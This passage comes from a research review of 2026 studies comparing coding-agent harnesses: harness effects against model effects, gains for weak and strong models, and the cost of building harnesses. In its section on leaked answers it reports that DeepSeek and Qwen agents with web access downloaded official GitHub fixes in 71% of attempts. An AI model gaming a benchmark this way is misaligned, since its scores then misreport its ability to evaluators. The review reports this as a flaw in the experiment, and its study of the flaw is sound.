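Li and colleagues found that models only sometimes do best in their own developer's harness, even though developers increasingly train models inside these harnesses. Claude Opus 5 does best in Claude Code on two benchmarks, by 3.5 and 1.1 points, but on Terminal-Bench it does 7.9 points better in OpenHands. GPT never does best in Codex. Of the four harnesses tested with DeepSeek V4 Pro, DeepSeek Harness is the worst on two benchmarks and the best on the third by a single task.

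*Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) compared two models, each in two harnesses, on tasks the models are unlikely to have seen in training. Most tasks came from four private codebases, and the rest were programming-contest problems published after the models' training data ended. Claude Opus 4.8 ran in Anthropic's agent toolkit and GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex toolkit. Both also ran in deepagents, an open harness that works with many providers' models. Each of the four model-harness pairings attempted 80 tasks twice.

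Claude solved 48.8% in Anthropic's harness and 50.0% in deepagents, a difference of −1.25 points (95% interval −10.0 to +7.5). GPT solved 55.6% in OpenAI's harness and 54.4% in deepagents, a difference of +1.25 points (95% interval −4.4 to +6.9). Arjmandi therefore found no average advantage for the developers' harnesses, but the data are also consistent with a true five-point advantage for either developer's harness. The 80 tasks are also an unusual selection, because Arjmandi first ran 256 tasks in the two developers' harnesses and kept all 24 on which they disagreed, which make up 30% of the final set.

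The average for Claude may combine two opposite effects. Anthropic's harness did 9.0 points worse than deepagents on the 61 tasks from private codebases and 23.7 points better on the 19 contest problems. Weighted by the number of tasks, these differences nearly cancel. Arjmandi chose this split after seeing the data, and 19 problems are very few, so the pattern needs a new test. GPT solved every contest problem in both harnesses, so its results could not show a similar pattern.

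Solve rates also don't show how long the work takes. Claude reached the 20-minute limit in 32 of 160 runs in deepagents and in one run in Anthropic's harness. Arjmandi counted 11 of those 32 as solved because the code already passed the tests when time ran out. Arjmandi also ran an older open-weight model, DeepSeek V3.2, in deepagents. It solved 19.7% of the tasks, and only 14 of 80 runs ended normally. That model ran in no other harness, so the low score could be due to the model, the harness or the hosting company.

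*HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026) offers wider but rougher evidence. It compares how well five models, including Kimi K3, improve other agents' harnesses across four kinds of task. Models did better in their own developer's harness than in OpenCode in 10 of 20 comparisons, and better than in mini-SWE-agent in only 6.

Claude Code can run Kimi, but according to OpenHands' *Open Models Are Closing the Coding Gap*, it "just doesn't work well" with that model. OpenHands makes a rival harness, and Liu and Han's measurements with other open-weight models do not support the general claim that a developer's harness works badly with other developers' models. Over two runs on the larger set of problems, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 82.7% and 84.0% in Claude Code and 82.9% and 84.3% in OpenCode. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code solved slightly more of the hard problems than OpenCode, but at about three times the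 cost per problem solved.

### How much the choice of harness matters

Published estimates of how much the harness affects scores range from almost nothing to about 27 points. The highest comes from *Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026), which tested agents on 350 software issues in eight programming languages. Scores varied by 27.4 points when Qwen 3.6-flash ran in five different harnesses, compared with 29.4 points when nine models ran in the same harness, OpenClaw. By these figures, the harness matters almost as much as the model, but with GLM 5.1, scores varied by only 12.5 points across the same five harnesses.

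The 27.4-point spread came from single runs. In a later version of the study, Zheng and colleagues ran each of seven harnesses three times with each of three models. The largest spread was still 24.3 points, again with Qwen 3.6-flash, so chance explains little of it. A single weak harness can explain much more. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, scores ranged from 71.5% in GenericAgent, a harness designed to use few tokens, to 81.7% in Hermes. Without GenericAgent and a version of it that the researchers had optimized on the test problems, the other five harnesses were within 5.6 points of each other. Hermes had the highest average with all three models, which is some of the better evidence that a harness can work well with different models.

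How a researcher connects the harness to the benchmark can matter more than the harness itself. OpenClaw with GLM 5.1 solved 19.1% of the issues when Zheng and colleagues made it write its repair as text, in the exact format programmers use for code changes. It solved 73.4% when it could edit the files directly and another program recorded the changes. Most of the failures in the first set-up were formatting errors.

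At the low end, Liu and Han compared three mature products: Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent. They ran seven models on the 45 hard problems and four of them on a larger set of 445. No harness led consistently. On the larger set, they could rule out a difference of more than five points in eight of twelve comparisons, and Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points. On the hard problems, changing the harness typically changed 13% of the outcomes, the same share that changed when they reran the same model with the same harness, while changing the model changed 26%.

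There were exceptions, and they point in opposite directions. OpenCode was the worst harness for Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set, partly because of the cut-off replies. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard problems, solving 27 of 45 in both runs, while mini-SWE-agent solved 21 and 20. On the larger set, the two harnesses were less than two points apart with that model, so a result that repeats on one set of tasks may not hold on another.

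Small samples and single runs make such differences hard to interpret. Liu and Han calculate that a test with 45 tasks detects a true difference of 13 points only about half the time, while one with 445 tasks detects a difference of five points 80% of the time. A single run can mislead even on a large sample. In their first run with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set, the three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of each other. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode. That gap was statistically significant in the second run alone, but over both runs it was 1.8 points and not significant.

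Claims that different harnesses solve different problems need the same caution. Zarzycki's Qwen model solved 100 issues in DeepSeek Harness and 101 in SWE-agent, but only 63 of these were the same. Zarzycki did not rerun the pairings, so some of the difference may be variation between runs. Liu and Han found no sign that any harness reliably wins particular tasks. When only one of two harnesses solved a task in each of two runs, the successful harness was the same both times in five cases and switched in seven. Running one harness twice might therefore solve almost as many extra issues as adding a second.

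Differences in the tasks probably explain much of the remaining disagreement. Most SWE-bench problems are short repairs, and strong models now solve nearly all of them, which leaves a harness little to add. Terminal-Bench 4.0 runs are much longer and have far more chances to hang, fill the context window or stop early. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) reports that having the harness shorten old tool results as the context window filled up produced large gains when space was tight and mostly small ones when there was plenty. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev ran two models in Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands on 50 terminal tasks. They found that scores differed by 0 to 8 points, though the tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. Tests of ten Qwen and DeepSeek models in *Beyond the Model* (2026) suggest that the model's strength may matter too.

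Some of the differences between studies come from leaked answers. In Liu and Han's early runs, agents had web access, and DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the official fix from GitHub in 71% of attempts. The researchers therefore discarded those runs and cut off the internet. Zheng and colleagues found that many of their test environments still contained later versions of the code, which included the fixes. Removing those versions lowered Claude Opus 4.7's score by eight points.

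A capable model probably fixes ordinary bugs about equally well in any mature harness. On long tasks, or with a small model, a harness's good score with one model is weak evidence that it will work well with another. In those cases, a trial run and a look at the logs are more informative than a leaderboard.

### Open-weight models in one minimal harness

A benchmark can avoid the problem of different harnesses by running every model in the same one. The SWE-bench team did this for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, using mini-SWE-agent and the same instructions for every model. *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026) lists the top ten. Claude Opus 4.5 led with 76.8%, and MiniMax M2.5, an open-weight model from a Chinese company, tied for second with 75.8%. Three more open-weight models made the list: GLM-5 (72.8%, the same as GPT-5.2), Kimi K2.5 (71.4%), and DeepSeek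 V3.2 (70.8%). OpenAI's best coding model at the time, GPT-5.3-Codex, was not tested.

The testing company Vals AI has since run newer models in the same harness. OpenHands quotes the July results, and Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) gives the September results.

| Date (2026) | Best closed model | Best open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| February | Claude Opus 4.5, 76.8% | MiniMax M2.5, 75.8% |
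| July | GPT-5.6 Sol, 96.2% | Kimi K3, 93.4% |
| September | Claude Opus 5, 97.0% | DeepSeek V4 Pro, 96.4% |

Using the same harness for every model makes comparison simpler, but scores still depend on how well each model suits that harness. A model poorly suited to mini-SWE-agent gets a low score there, as gpt-oss did in Zarzycki's tests, even if it would do well in another harness. The strongest open-weight models evidently don't have this problem.

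The small gaps in the table reflect this benchmark more than coding in general. According to OpenHands, the best open-weight score in July on SWE-bench Pro, a harder related benchmark, was 62.1%, for GLM-5.2, compared with 80.0% for Claude Fable 5. The company also publishes an index that compares models by type of work in its own harness. An earlier edition placed GLM-5.1 near the top for building web interfaces, while Claude and GPT were clearly ahead at writing large programs from scratch.

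The gap between DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 5 depends heavily on the benchmark. The August version of DeepSeek V4 Pro is 0.6 points behind on SWE-bench Verified, but OpenAI found in an audit that models may have seen some of that benchmark's answers in training. When Li and colleagues tested the same version on Terminal-Bench 4.0, it solved between two and six of the 63 tasks, depending on the harness, while Claude Opus 5 solved between 19 and 36.

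## Whether weak models gain less from harnesses than strong ones

Open-weight models usually trail closed ones, so free harnesses would narrow the gap if they help weak models more and widen it if they help strong models more. Published studies support both possibilities, partly because they measure the gain differently. Much of the remaining disagreement comes from differences in task length and in the kind of help the harness gives.

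### Three measures of harness gain

Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI4AI at Test-Time*, had strong models write harnesses for a weaker one, GPT-5.4-mini. In the best run, its average score on four sets of questions rose from 0.49 to 0.91. There are at least three ways to express that rise:

- **Points gained:** 0.91 − 0.49 = 0.42, or 42 percentage points.
- **Relative gain:** 0.42 / 0.49 = 0.86, so the score is 86% higher than before.
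- **Share of failures removed:** the model originally failed on 1 − 0.49 = 0.51 of the questions, and 0.42 / 0.51 = 0.82, so the harness removed 82% of the failures.

The choice of measure matters when comparing two models. Suppose a stronger model rises from 0.90 to 0.98 with the same harness. The harness removes 80% of its failures, almost the same share as for the weak model, even though its gain of 8 points (9% in relative terms) is far smaller than the weak model's.

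All three measures can mislead. Absolute gain is limited for strong models, since one that starts at 90% can't gain more than 10 points. Relative gain is huge for models that start near zero and undefined for those that start at zero. In *LongHarness Bench* (2026), a test of reasoning over long inputs, Qwen3.8-27B scores 0% without a harness and 38.5% in its best one. The share of failures removed includes failures that no harness could fix, such as those caused by faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified.

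For someone who wants work done, the gain in percentage points is probably the most useful measure, because it is the number of extra tasks the agent finishes per hundred. Relative gain matters when attempts are easy to repeat and check. At a success rate of 0.49, each success takes about two attempts on average, and at 0.91 it takes 1.1. For someone who uses the results without checking them, the remaining failures matter most.

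None of these measures shows which tasks the harness helped the agent solve. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) describes a case in which an optimized harness raised the average single-attempt success rate but made the agent worse at the harder problems.

### The two arguments

The argument that weak models gain less runs as follows:

1. Much of what a harness offers, such as tools, written procedures and error messages, helps only if the model uses it correctly.
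2. Weak models often misuse tools and stray from instructions, especially in long runs.
3. So weak models get less out of the same harness.

The argument that they gain more starts from a different kind of help:

1. Weak models fail many tasks for reasons a program can detect. They stop early, repeat the same action or give the answer in the wrong format.
2. A harness can prevent or repair these failures with ordinary code, whatever the model does.
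3. Strong models fail in these ways less often, so the harness has less to repair.

There is good evidence that weak models make poor use of what a harness provides. In *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026), agents worked through a series of tasks while another model wrote up lessons from earlier attempts as skills for the agents to load. On one benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 loaded at least one skill in 96% of its runs, while Qwen3-32B did so in 25%. In one run, Qwen3-32B chose the right skill but put the loading request inside a larger action, so the harness didn't recognise it.

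Models also did not always follow the skills they loaded. Opus followed its loaded skills in 76% of runs and Qwen3-32B in 14%, as rated by a judge model. In a task to turn an essay into an audiobook, Qwen3-32B loaded a skill that listed several methods, but it tried only one and stopped when that method failed. The judge also scored how closely each model followed its instructions over time. Qwen3-32B's score fell from 0.52 just after loading to 0.13 at the end of the run, while Opus's fell only from 0.89 to 0.80.

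There is also good evidence for the other argument. *Mingbird* (2026), which introduces a harness for very small models, argues that some of their failures are failures of control that software can fix. Wang and Huang (2026) tested this harness, their own, in *Harness Leverage Across Model Size*. When they removed a rule that blocks repeated tool calls, the average score of a model with 0.75 billion parameters fell by 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the agent produced no output file on eight of 18 tasks. A model needs no skill to benefit from this rule. But turning off Mingbird's main feature, a set of checks it runs before letting the model end a task, had no clear effect on the score at any model size.

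The two arguments are compatible because the first applies to help that the model has to use, and the second to help that the harness imposes. A harness in which a model reviews its own work depends heavily on the model. *Harness-Zero* (2026) compared an optimized harness made of ordinary code with one in which a second copy of the model reviews each step and can replace it. On one benchmark, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 4 points higher with the reviewer than with the code, while Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a much weaker model, scored 12 points lower. The Qwen reviewer replaced 66% of the steps it reviewed, and its changes did more harm than good.

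### A fifty-step example

A simple model shows how weak and strong models can both gain less than those in between. The numbers are illustrative and don't come from an experiment. Suppose that a task takes 50 steps, that the agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and that one uncorrected error ruins the task. The agent then succeeds with probability *p*⁵⁰. Now add a harness that repairs 80% of errors. The chance of an uncorrected error at each step falls from 1 − *p* to 0.2(1 − *p*), so the agent succeeds with probability

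(1 − 0.2(1 − *p*))⁵⁰.

| *p* | Success without the harness | Success with it | Points gained | Success rate multiplied by | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | about 0% | 5% | 5 | 2.5 million | 5% |
| 0.95 | 8% | 61% | 53 | 7.9 | 57% |
| 0.99 | 61% | 90% | 30 | 1.5 | 76% |

Which model gains the most from the same harness depends on how the gain is measured. The middle model gains the most points, the weakest has by far the largest relative gain, and the strongest has the largest percentage reduction in failures.

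The weakest model gains few points because, even after the repairs, it makes a lasting error about once every 17 steps of a 50-step task. The strongest model gains fewer points than the middle one partly because it already succeeds 61% of the time.

The result also depends on task length. On a task with ten steps instead of 50, the harness raises the weakest model's success rate from 3% to 54%, the middle model's from 60% to 90% and the strongest model's from 90% to 98%. The weakest model gains the most percentage points. So a study of short tasks could find that harnesses mainly help weak models while a study of long tasks found the opposite, even with the same models and harness.

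The early evidence came mostly from short tasks. In 2024 Andrew Ng drew attention to results on HumanEval, a set of small Python exercises. GPT-3.5 solved 48% of them on its own and up to 95% in an agent loop, while GPT-4 solved 67% on its own. Both models are long obsolete, and such small exercises provide little evidence about work that takes an agent hours.

The example assumes that steps are independent. In practice, errors cluster, because a model that misuses a tool once tends to misuse it again, as Kimi K3 does with its malformed file edits. One change to the harness can then remove a cluster of errors. Agents also correct many of their own errors, so *p* is best read as the chance that a step leaves no lasting damage.

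The other main assumption is that the harness repairs the same share of errors for every model, which is false if the first argument is right. Suppose the middle model ignored most of the harness's warnings, so that only 20% of its errors were repaired. Its success rate would then rise from 8% to 13%, a gain of 5 points, while the strongest model would still gain 30.

### Planning, tools and context management by model size

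The best test of these ideas is *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers built one harness, kept its loop fixed, and varied its context management, planning and special tools. Their main models were three sizes of Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron-3, with 30, 120 and 550 billion parameters, and the 128-billion-parameter Mistral-Medium-3.5. For each model on each of two benchmarks, they tested five ways of managing context at four window sizes, then ran one test without planning and one without the special tools. That makes 22 settings for each of the eight pairs of model and benchmark, or 176 in all.

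The table shows how many percentage points each part added. The context figures are the four methods' average gains over no context management, at a window of 32,000 tokens.

| Part of the harness | Benchmark | 30B | 120B | 550B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | SWE-bench Verified | +11.6 | −2.6 | −2.0 |
| Planning | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | +4.5 | 0.0 | −1.1 |
| Special tools, instead of only a shell | SWE-bench Verified | +15.0 | +1.6 | −3.6 |
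| Special tools, instead of only a shell | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | +10.1 | +4.5 | −5.6 |
| Context management | SWE-bench Verified | +12.2 | +30.4 | +48.4 |
| Context management | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | +6.2 | +6.7 | +6.3 |

Planning and tools help the smallest model most, while context management on SWE-bench Verified helps the largest most. These differences are large enough to hold under all three measures. With context management, for example, the 550B model rises from 6.4% to about 55%, while the 30B model rises from 9.4% to about 22%.

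The planning component prompts the model to write a task list, lets it update the list, and shows the current version at every turn. Without it, half of the 30B model's runs on SWE-bench Verified lasted five turns or fewer, and 69% ended before the model had edited any file. With it, the median run lasted 40 turns, and 28% ended before any edit. This seems to fit the second argument, since the list kept the model working when it would otherwise have stopped.

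The 550B model didn't need this help, but planning still made it more efficient, which success rates alone wouldn't show. The median run fell from 108 turns to 74, mostly because the model spent less time rechecking finished work, and the cost per task fell by 30%.

Without the special tools for reading, writing, editing and searching files, a model has to do all of this with shell commands. The 30B model often kept calling tools that it had presumably learned in training but that the harness no longer provided. Such a call ended 66% of its shell-only runs on Terminal-Bench. The 550B model wrote longer commands that did several things at once. On SWE-bench Verified, it solved slightly more problems this way, at less than half the cost.

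Context management follows a different pattern because without it, any model's run ends when the context window fills up. At 32,000 tokens without management, all three Nemotron models solved only 6% to 11% of SWE-bench Verified, and the largest did worst. When the harness shortened the history, the models could keep working and their differences in ability showed. At 128,000 tokens, the gain nearly disappears for the 30B model and shrinks to about 6 points for the 550B model. Context management therefore helps most when a user's hardware allows only a short context window, especially if the model is capable.

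Mistral-Medium-3.5 is hard to fit into any rule based on model strength. It scores about as well as the largest Nemotron on SWE-bench Verified, but its score there drops 23 points without the special tools. On Terminal-Bench, its score rises 7 points without them. Fan and colleagues point out that it already does most of its Terminal-Bench work through the shell but relies on the special tools for SWE-bench.

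Fan and colleagues ran each task once per setting, and Terminal-Bench 2.1 has only 89 tasks, so most of the differences there could be due to chance. The large effects on SWE-bench Verified, a much bigger benchmark, are less likely to be due to chance. The study also tested planning and tools only with a long context window and one method of managing it.

Parameter count is also a rough guide to strength. Cho (2026), in *It's Not the Capability*, gave models 24 small file-editing and reporting tasks with short, moderate or long instructions. A Qwen model with 2 billion parameters solved none of the tasks with the short version, 58% with the moderate one and 4% with the long one. A Gemma model of about the same size solved 92% with all three. Cho ran each task once and varied only the prompt, so this is weak evidence about complete harnesses. But the Qwen model's swings are too large to be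 chance, and they show that longer instructions can hurt a small model.

### Gains that peak in the middle

Lin and colleagues' results on SWE-bench Verified look much like the fifty-step example. The gain here is the improvement after a model has written skills into the harness.

| Model | Success rate before | Points gained | Relative gain | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 3.6% | 4.4 | 122% | 5% |
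| Qwen3-235B | 20.7% | 19.3 | 93% | 24% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 26.2% | 15.8 | 60% | 21% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.0% | 2.4 | 4% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2% | 2.8 | 4% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.2% | 2.6 | 4% | 10% |

As in the example, the middle models gain the most points and the weakest has the largest relative gain. But the strongest models' failures fall by a much smaller share than the example predicts. Many of the problems that Opus still fails may be too hard for it or have faulty tests, and written advice can't fix either.

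The peak is less regular on the other two benchmarks. On a test of tool use, gpt-oss-120b gained the most, 7.0 points. On SkillsBench, Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 15.1 points, Qwen3-32B and Opus gained 5.8 each, and Qwen3-235B gained only 1.1. Lin and colleagues report each model's best result from three versions of the skills, which tends to inflate the gains.

*Beyond the Model* compared OpenCode with mini-SWE-agent on 300 problems from SWE-bench Pro. With Qwen models, OpenCode's lead fell from about 6 points for the weakest model to 2.7 for the strongest. With DeepSeek models, OpenCode made little difference to the weakest, helped those in the middle more, and led by 0.6 points with the strongest, V4 Pro. The drop among Qwen models is about ten problems, so it could be due to chance.

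The same study found that, on longer and more open-ended work, the strong models benefited most. ProgramBench asks an agent to write a whole program that behaves like an existing one, which can take tens of thousands of lines of code. Only the newest models consistently did better on it in OpenCode. On the full benchmark, OpenCode added 8.8 points for Qwen3.7-Max and 7.3 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. This fits the fifty-step example, in which the largest gain shifts towards stronger models as tasks get longer.

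*Beyond the Model* also tested parts of a harness separately on ProgramBench. Context compression lowered both models' scores by 4 to 5 points, whereas Fan and colleagues found large gains from it. The size of the context window probably explains the difference. Fan and colleagues saw gains when the window was too small for the task, while the ProgramBench agents had a budget of 350,000 tokens and lost details of the program they were copying when their context was compressed.

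Trends across a handful of models are easy to misread. Wang and Huang tested their harness, Mingbird, on four models with up to 4.7 billion parameters and couldn't tell whether its benefit grows or shrinks with model size. Mingbird's lead over one rival harness grew as the models improved, because the rival scored badly with every model. Its lead over another shrank because both harnesses got perfect scores on many tasks with the largest model. Including the one model from a different family produced a peak in the trend.

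### Sensitivity to the choice of harness

In *Harness-Bench*, Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026) studied the related question of how much a model's score depends on its harness. They ran ten models in seven harnesses on 274 tasks, most of them office work and software engineering, and gave partial credit. For each model, they calculated the standard deviation of its seven average scores. Models with higher averages varied less across harnesses, with a rank correlation of −0.76.

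This supports the view that weaker models are more sensitive to the harness, but it doesn't show how much they gain from one, because no model was tested without a harness. A model's scores can also vary widely because one harness is bad for it. Qwen3.8-27B's scores varied far more than any other model's, from 65.1 in OpenCode to 25.9 in Goose. In the runs that Yao and colleagues inspected, it tried 69 times to call tools that Goose doesn't have, nearly always to read a file. Other models used Goose's shell to read text files.

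Part of the correlation is also built into the method, because a very bad pairing both lowers a model's average and raises its variation. Qwen3.8-27B has the lowest average of the ten models, but only because it scores so poorly in Goose and Nanobot. When each model runs in its best harness, it beats Gemma 4 31B by more than 5 points. Without Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma 4 31B, the correlation among the other eight models is −0.52, which could be chance.

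The pattern disappears if only perfect results count. The correlation between a model's average score and the variation in its rate of fully completed tasks across harnesses is +0.16. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average score, but its rate of perfect results ranged from 23% in Claude Code to 32% in Hermes. Strong models may get most of a task right in any harness but still depend on the harness for the last details.

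An even smaller model's performance also depends heavily on the harness. In *Blind Spots* (2026), Qwen3.5-9B scored 43.1 on terminal tasks in a harness designed for small models and 25.0 in OpenHands. The paper attributes some of small models' difficulties to complicated tool formats.

### Strong models as harness builders

A small group might get around the problem by having a strong model write a harness for a weak one. Qian and colleagues tested this with four sets of questions about what people in a story know, believe or want. The strong model, or builder, received 195 sample questions with answers. It could write any code, test it on the sample and revise it. The researchers then ran the finished harness on all 3,900 questions.

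Every one of the 57 harnesses written for GPT-5.4-mini raised its score. The average result was 0.76, compared with 0.49 without a harness and 0.62 for the larger GPT-5.4 without one. Five of the builders also wrote harnesses for a stronger model, Gemini-3.5-flash, which allows a direct comparison:

| Model | Before | After (average) | Points gained | Relative gain | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
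| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.488 | 0.750 | 26 | 54% | 51% |
| Gemini-3.5-flash | 0.761 | 0.871 | 11 | 14% | 46% |

Qian and colleagues conclude that the weaker model gains more, and it does, both in points and in relative terms, but the harnesses removed about half of each model's failures. They also propose a "headroom law", which says that models gain more the further their starting score is from perfect (a correlation of 0.75). A harness that removed half of every model's failures would produce this same pattern, so the law doesn't show that weak models make better use of a harness.

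GPT-5.4-mini also gained more consistently than Gemini, which the averages don't show. It improved with every builder on every set of questions. Almost all of Gemini's gain came from one set, BigToM, where its score rose from 0.49 to 0.92. Gemini did worse with the harness than without it in nine of 20 comparisons, usually on questions it already answered well.

The first of two serious objections to applying these results to agents is that the tasks are separate questions with short answers. An agent that repairs software must take many steps that depend on each other, and a harness has to keep it on course throughout. Weak models gain most when tasks are short, as the fifty-step example shows, so these results probably overstate how much the same approach would help a weak model on long tasks.

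The other objection is that ordinary code partly replaced the model. In the best run, fixed rules and programs answered 86% of the questions without using GPT-5.4-mini's judgement. One harness written by Claude Opus 4.7 answered all of them this way and scored 0.88. Any model would get the same score in that harness, so the weakest would show the largest gain. Across the 18 runs where Qian and colleagues tracked this, harnesses that answered more questions in code tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.72.

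This worked because BigToM generates its stories from templates, and the answer often depends on whether a character saw something change. Code answered about 94% of BigToM's questions on average, but only 36% of those in MuMA-ToM, which involve several people and free-form dialogue. GPT-5.4-mini still improved on MuMA-ToM, from 0.47 to 0.86 on average with harnesses by GPT-5.5, so the harnesses probably also helped the model itself. A weak model also gained a lot in LongHarness Bench, on other tasks that don't require long agent runs. GLM-5.3 rose from 9.5% without a harness to 42.5% in its best one, while GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 60% to 68%.

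A builder's ability seems to matter more when the builder can write programs than when it can only give advice. Harnesses for GPT-5.4-mini averaged 0.88 when GPT-5.5 wrote them, 0.68 when GPT-5.4-mini wrote its own, and 0.56 when the weakest builder wrote them. Lin and colleagues found almost no such effect. Skills written by Qwen3.5-9B helped agents about as much as those written by Claude Opus 4.6, and the best and worst of seven writers differed by at most 3.1 points on any benchmark. The likely reason is that their writers could only give advice, which the agent still had to load and follow, while the builders in the other study could write programs that carried out the task. A strong model can therefore help a weak one most when the task is regular enough to turn into a program.

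## What it costs to build and run a competitive harness

A harness can raise a model's score and still not be worth building if it takes months to write or doubles the bill for tokens. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed ways of improving a model after training, including tools, prompting methods and harnesses. For each technique, they estimated how much extra training compute would have raised scores by the same amount. Most techniques were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in compute, and some to more than a twentyfold increase, while fine-tuning typically cost under 1% as much as the original training. They warned that a wide range of people could therefore improve frontier models.

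That comparison applies to a laboratory choosing between a bigger training run and a better harness. Someone who downloads an open-weight model doesn't have that choice, so their remaining costs are writing the harness, adapting it when the model changes, and running it.

### Cost per solved task

Suppose a harness costs *F* to build and its owner uses it for *N* attempts. Each attempt costs *c*, mostly in tokens, and succeeds with probability *s*. The owner spends *F* + *Nc* in total and solves about *Ns* tasks, so

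cost per solved task = (*F*/*N* + *c*)/*s*.

Pi and DeepSeek Harness are both free to download, so *F* is zero for each, but the same model cost about five times as much per solved task in DeepSeek Harness. When Li and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench 4.0 in Pi, each attempt cost $4.66 and 60.3% succeeded, so a solved task cost about $7.70. In DeepSeek Harness, each attempt cost $19.94 and 52.4% succeeded, so a solved task cost about $38.

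If a firm pays a programmer $10,000 to write a harness exactly as good as Pi, that adds $100 to the cost of each attempt over 100 attempts, and a solved task costs about $174. Over 10,000 attempts, it adds $1 to each, and a solved task costs about $9.40. Free harnesses therefore help small users most, because small users would have fewer attempts to spread the cost of writing their own across.

### What the extra code buys

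*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven harnesses. The core of mini-SWE-agent has about 100 lines, while Codex has about 1.1 million. The paper concludes that most of the extra code has little to do with finishing tasks. About three-fifths of OpenCode's code, excluding tests, is for its terminal, web and desktop interfaces and its developer kit. Codex has plugins, a voice feature and a large amount of code for connecting to other applications.

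Some of the extra code is for safety. Codex has sandboxes for three operating systems and can have a second model review requests for permission, while mini-SWE-agent itself has little more than limits on steps and spending. Users can do without most of these protections if they run an agent in a disposable container, but probably not if they run it on a laptop full of personal files.

The benchmark scores that Barbaste and colleagues mention are weak evidence that small harnesses do as well as large ones, because they come from the harnesses' own developers and from different models. Liu and Han offer better evidence. They found almost no average difference between Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent. In three other tests, they removed Claude Code's file-editing tools, removed its shell, and used a release from a year earlier. Each time, Claude Opus 5 stayed within one task of its normal result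 on their 45 hard problems. Tests that small could miss a real loss in performance, but not a huge one.

Harness features can also go unused. Fan and colleagues built a store that let models retrieve old tool results the harness had cut from their context. The models rarely used it, and their scores didn't improve.

Newer releases of a harness don't reliably improve results. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 35 successive releases of Qwen Code with the same model on 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified. The number of problems solved did not rise significantly, but token use nearly doubled. Fifty problems are too few to judge any single release, but a steady improvement across all 35 releases should have been visible. Releases with more new features tended to solve more problems (a correlation of 0.44) and use more tokens, so some of the additions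 may have helped before other changes cancelled the benefit.

The same study shows that *F* is an ongoing cost for a large harness. The five open projects that Ben Sghaier and colleagues examined averaged between 1.5 and 18 releases a week, and about 30% of the changes fixed bugs. A small group can use a public harness that others maintain, or keep its own harness small enough to need little maintenance.

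A few lines of harness code, such as a default time limit on commands, can determine whether a model finishes a task, as Kimi K3's failures in Pi showed. The main cost of building a small harness may be finding out which lines it needs.

### Whether a model can write the harness

The programmer in the $10,000 example may not be necessary. *Doc2Harness* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had 19 models write a harness from a specification that merged the user documentation of twelve harnesses, including Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode. Each model got two hours, the specification, and about 70 lines of code that defined the required interfaces. The models worked inside OpenCode with no internet access, and each repeated the exercise three times.

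They then ran each finished harness through 328 scripted sessions. A program that sends fixed replies replaced the model, so the results don't depend on how well a real model performs. The tests check what the harness sends to the model, which files it changes, what its commands print and how it exits.

In one test, the scripted model tries to read a file outside the project through a link, and the harness passes if it doesn't return the file's contents. A harness with a broken reading tool would also pass, so Ge and colleagues check that the tool can read a file inside the project through a link, and they fail the harness if it can't. They use similar controls for 130 of the tests.

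| Model | Tests passed | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.1% | 7,964 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 46.7% | 13,845 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 45.8% | 16,681 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 43.8% | 2,745 |
| GLM-5.3 | 42.1% | 8,186 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 40.2% | 5,519 |
| Kimi K3 | 38.3% | 5,967 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 31.9% | 4,169 |
| Hy3 (the weakest) | 27.4% | 2,690 |

No model came close to reproducing a full product in two hours. The best open-weight models were not far behind the best closed ones, and GLM-5.3 outscored Claude Opus 4.8, which passed 38.0% of the tests. Models that wrote more code generally passed more tests (a correlation of 0.63), though GPT-5.6 Sol came within about two points of Qwen3.8 Max with a sixth as much code.

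The scores are weak evidence of how well a real model would work in these harnesses. Many of the tests cover features such as permission modes, saved memory and in-session commands, which most repairs don't need. mini-SWE-agent would presumably fail most of them, yet strong models solve about as many SWE-bench problems in it as in Claude Code. On average, the harnesses passed only 26% of the tests that run without a person at the keyboard, compared with 80% of those for interactive use, a weakness that would matter more to someone automating work.

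Before accepting a harness, the benchmark checked that it installed and had the required commands, but it also gave the models no feedback on whether the features worked. Anyone building a harness for their own use would try it, find the faults and have the model fix them, so GPT-6 Astra could probably score well above the 53% with a patient user. A model now seems able to build a basic harness in a few hours, but copying everything in Claude Code would take much longer.

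### Adapting a harness to a new model

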